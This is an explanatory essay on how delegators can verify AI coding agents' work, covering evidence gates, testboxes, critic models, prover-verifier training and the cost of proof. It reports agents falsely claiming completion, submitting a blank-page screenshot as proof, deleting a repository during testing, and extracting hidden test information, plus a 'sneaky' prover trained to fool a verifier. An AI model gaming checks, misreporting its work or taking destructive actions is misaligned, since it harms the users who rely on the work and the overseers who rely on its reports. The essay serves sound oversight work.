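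The agent can also mark the points it is least sure of. For the rowing club, that means M004's renewal date, "03/04/2026". An agent may not notice that it has guessed, so a rule is safer where one exists. A script can flag every date whose first two numbers differ and are both 12 or lower, since either could be the month. The secretary would then look up those members and could check a sample of the rest.

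### Fitting the evidence to the reader

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that an agent should choose its evidence to suit the task and the person. For a program that processes data, the evidence might be a short document describing the main steps, including how the program handled missing values. For a web page, the evidence should be something the user can see. They note that experienced developers prefer to inspect the code, while beginners rely more on plain explanations and visible results.

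They also define how verifiable an agent's work is:

Verifiability = average agreement between the person's verdict and the true verdict

The definition is useful because it depends on what people conclude, not on how much evidence they receive. By this measure, 78 citations that nobody opens add nothing to a report. But the measure can mislead when an agent is usually right. If 80% of its work is correct, someone who accepts everything without looking scores 0.8. Researchers would need to report scores for correct and incorrect work separately, along with the time each verdict took. The paper sets out a position and doesn't test whether evidence chosen this way improves people's verdicts.

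### A company that asks for proof with every change

*Make Every PR Prove Itself*, a post by the security company Abnormal AI, describes a working version of these ideas. The company's agents open more than 200 pull requests a day. The post is the company's own account and also a recruitment advertisement, so it is better evidence of how such a system works than of how well it works.

Each task starts with a written plan, posted on the pull request before any code exists. The plan sorts checks into those that can run on an ordinary development machine, those that need a "testbox", and those that need human judgment. A testbox is a temporary copy of the service under test, with its own databases, in conditions close to the live system. Each check that needs human judgment must come with a reason why the other two kinds are not enough.

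The right evidence depends on the change. In one case, an agent had to make a service return two more stored values for each message: when the company's rules had evaluated it, and how long after sending that happened. The agent put four records with known times into a test database, started the real service and requested the records a few at a time. Every value matched, and each record came back exactly once. The reviewer could compare four known inputs with four outputs instead of working out from the code whether the service would return them correctly.

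Abnormal changed its screenshot tool after an agent submitted a screenshot of a blank page as proof. The server had returned a success status and the page had the right title, but its content never loaded. The tool now reports what fraction of the pixels differ from the most common colour, along with the text on the page. A blank page would score close to zero, but a page with the wrong content could still score well, so someone has to read the text.

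The second failure was harder to see because it produced no error. A testbox is supposed to redirect the service to a private database, but two parts of the company's software ignored the redirection. In Abnormal's words, "a working connection to the wrong database looks exactly like a working connection." A separate program now records each testbox's connections, and the company compares them with the plan.

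Abnormal gives no figures for review time or for faults that reached customers, before or after the change. It reports over 3,000 testboxes in a month, but 200 pull requests a day would come to more than 4,000 a month on working days alone. Some changes may not need a testbox and some may share one, but the post does not show that every pull request came with proof from a realistic environment.

### Refusing "done" without fresh evidence

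Abnormal leaves it to the agent or an engineer to start a testbox. A stricter design is an evidence gate, a rule in the harness that blocks the agent from marking a task as done until the harness holds a suitable record. For the login fix, the gate could require all of the following:

- The harness itself ran the agreed checks.
- They ran on the exact commit in the pull request.
- Every check passed, and none was skipped.

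If the agent edits the code after testing, the commit identifier changes and the old record is no longer valid. A gate would also have stopped the agents in Khan and Kumar K S's study that claimed to be finished without checking their last edit.

The harness should also accept "blocked" as a final status, with the failed command attached. If the test database is unavailable, an agent that can only report "done" has a reason to weaken the check or replace the database with a mock. Passing the gate doesn't show that the agreed checks were good ones. The blank page would have passed until someone changed the screenshot tool to measure blankness.

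### Which automatic reviews improve the work

An agent that checks its work before handing it over should leave fewer errors for the delegator to find. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 designs for this checking, which fall into four groups. The study ran seven coding models from Chinese companies on about 30 tasks from each of two tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. Without added checking, the models solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

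| Design | Change on Terminal-Bench, in points | Change on SWE-bench Verified, in points | Cost compared with no added checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Completion gates that send the agent back to check its own work | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76 times |
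| Review by a separate model before acceptance | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

Some of these gates asked the agent to inspect its changes or run checks, and others simply rejected its claim to be finished. None required particular evidence, so the study doesn't measure gates that do. The best gate performed about as well as the separate reviewer on SWE-bench Verified but cost about 50% more than the plain agent.

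The separate reviewer, or critic, was a cheaper model that started without the agent's conversation. It was given the task and the agent's changes, and it could run its own tests but not edit the work. On one task, an agent wrote a search pattern to extract dates from a log, tested it and declared success. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent then fixed the pattern. A failing test like this is also good evidence for a person, who can run it to confirm the failure.

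Giving the critic the agent's full trace raised its cost by 29% to 43% and did not consistently improve the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes. More review helped, with diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, one critic brought the average to 62.7%, two rounds of review to 65.6% and four rounds to 66.1%.

An agent can also do damage while checking its work. One agent, told at the start to test its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, removed a component the task required, and failed a task it had passed without the instruction. Another left test content on the branches the task was meant to publish.

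With about 90 runs per model on each test, one extra success moves a model's score by about a percentage point, so small differences between designs mean little. The same critic model did all the reviewing, and a different one might do better or worse. The programs that graded SWE-bench Verified have known flaws. Even with the best design, more than a third of the Terminal-Bench runs failed, so a critic's approval can't replace the delegator's own checks.

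### Training models to write checkable answers

A critic checks the agent's work in whatever form the agent produced it. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried training a model to write answers that are easier to check, using school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier was trained on wrong solutions that were increasingly hard to detect.

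As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder to follow, but the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than one trained only to be right. Later that year, Wen and colleagues reported that rewarding a model for approval could make its wrong answers more convincing, which is roughly what the sneaky prover was trained to do.

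With formal proof, a model can search for a solution in whatever way works best and then translate it into a form that a program can check, so nobody has to make the search itself readable. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives the company's figures for its model's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. The model spent about 88 hours on a solution and another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, formalising and verifying it.

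### Do cheap checks distort the work?

An agent that knows how its work will be checked may try to pass the check without fully doing the task. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting information about hidden tests, and a login fix that accepts only "Anna@Example.com" would pass the first of the developer's four checks. Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach prevents it from altering them, but the agent may still guess them. A better defence is to choose some of the test inputs after the work is finished. A script could pick ten customers from the test database after the agent submits, change random letters in their addresses to capitals, and try to log in as each one. The agent can then pass reliably only by handling capitals in general. This works for tasks where a program can generate new cases and the right answer for each, but not for a written recommendation.

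People may also delegate what is easy to check and neglect what matters more. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge a similar problem in their own test, which gives no credit for showing that a problem is tied to a more famous one, though mathematicians would value that, and can't measure the ability to find good questions. Wang, Yang and colleagues similarly warn that researchers concentrate on benchmark tasks with clear pass marks, while people increasingly use coding agents for work such as data analysis and design, where a universal pass mark is hard to define. Neither paper measures whether delegators have changed what they ask for.

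Most jobs have parts that are easy to check and parts that aren't. No test can settle whether the shop should replace passwords with emailed links, because that is a judgment about customers. But a program can check the facts behind the judgment, such as how many customers reset a password last month. An agent can supply the script that checks those facts and state separately which part is opinion. Abnormal's third group of checks also helps the reviewer see where to focus. The danger is that a page full of passing checks distracts the reader from the one sentence that no check covers.

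### What the evidence costs

Evidence can take far more time and computing to produce than the work itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised, according to Epoch AI. Later proofs that need the same result should be easier to formalise.

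For ordinary work, evidence is worth producing if it costs less than the checking it replaces. Suppose the agent spends $1 of computing on a test copy of the shop, and the developer, whose time costs $1 a minute, reads the result in two minutes. Without the test copy, the developer would need 15 minutes to download the branch, start the shop and try the login, so the evidence saves $12. For a spelling correction on the help page, the diff shows everything in a few seconds, and a test copy would be a waste. Requiring the same proof for every change would therefore cost more than it saves on small changes, and reviewers would learn to skim the proof.

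Whether a test system is worth building also depends on how often it will be used. Abnormal reports that a testbox takes a median of 112 seconds to start, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a full deployment. But it had to build the system first, and its agents share one running environment so that each extra test uses few additional resources. For a shop whose agent makes one change a month, the four written checks and a test copy of the site are probably the better choice.
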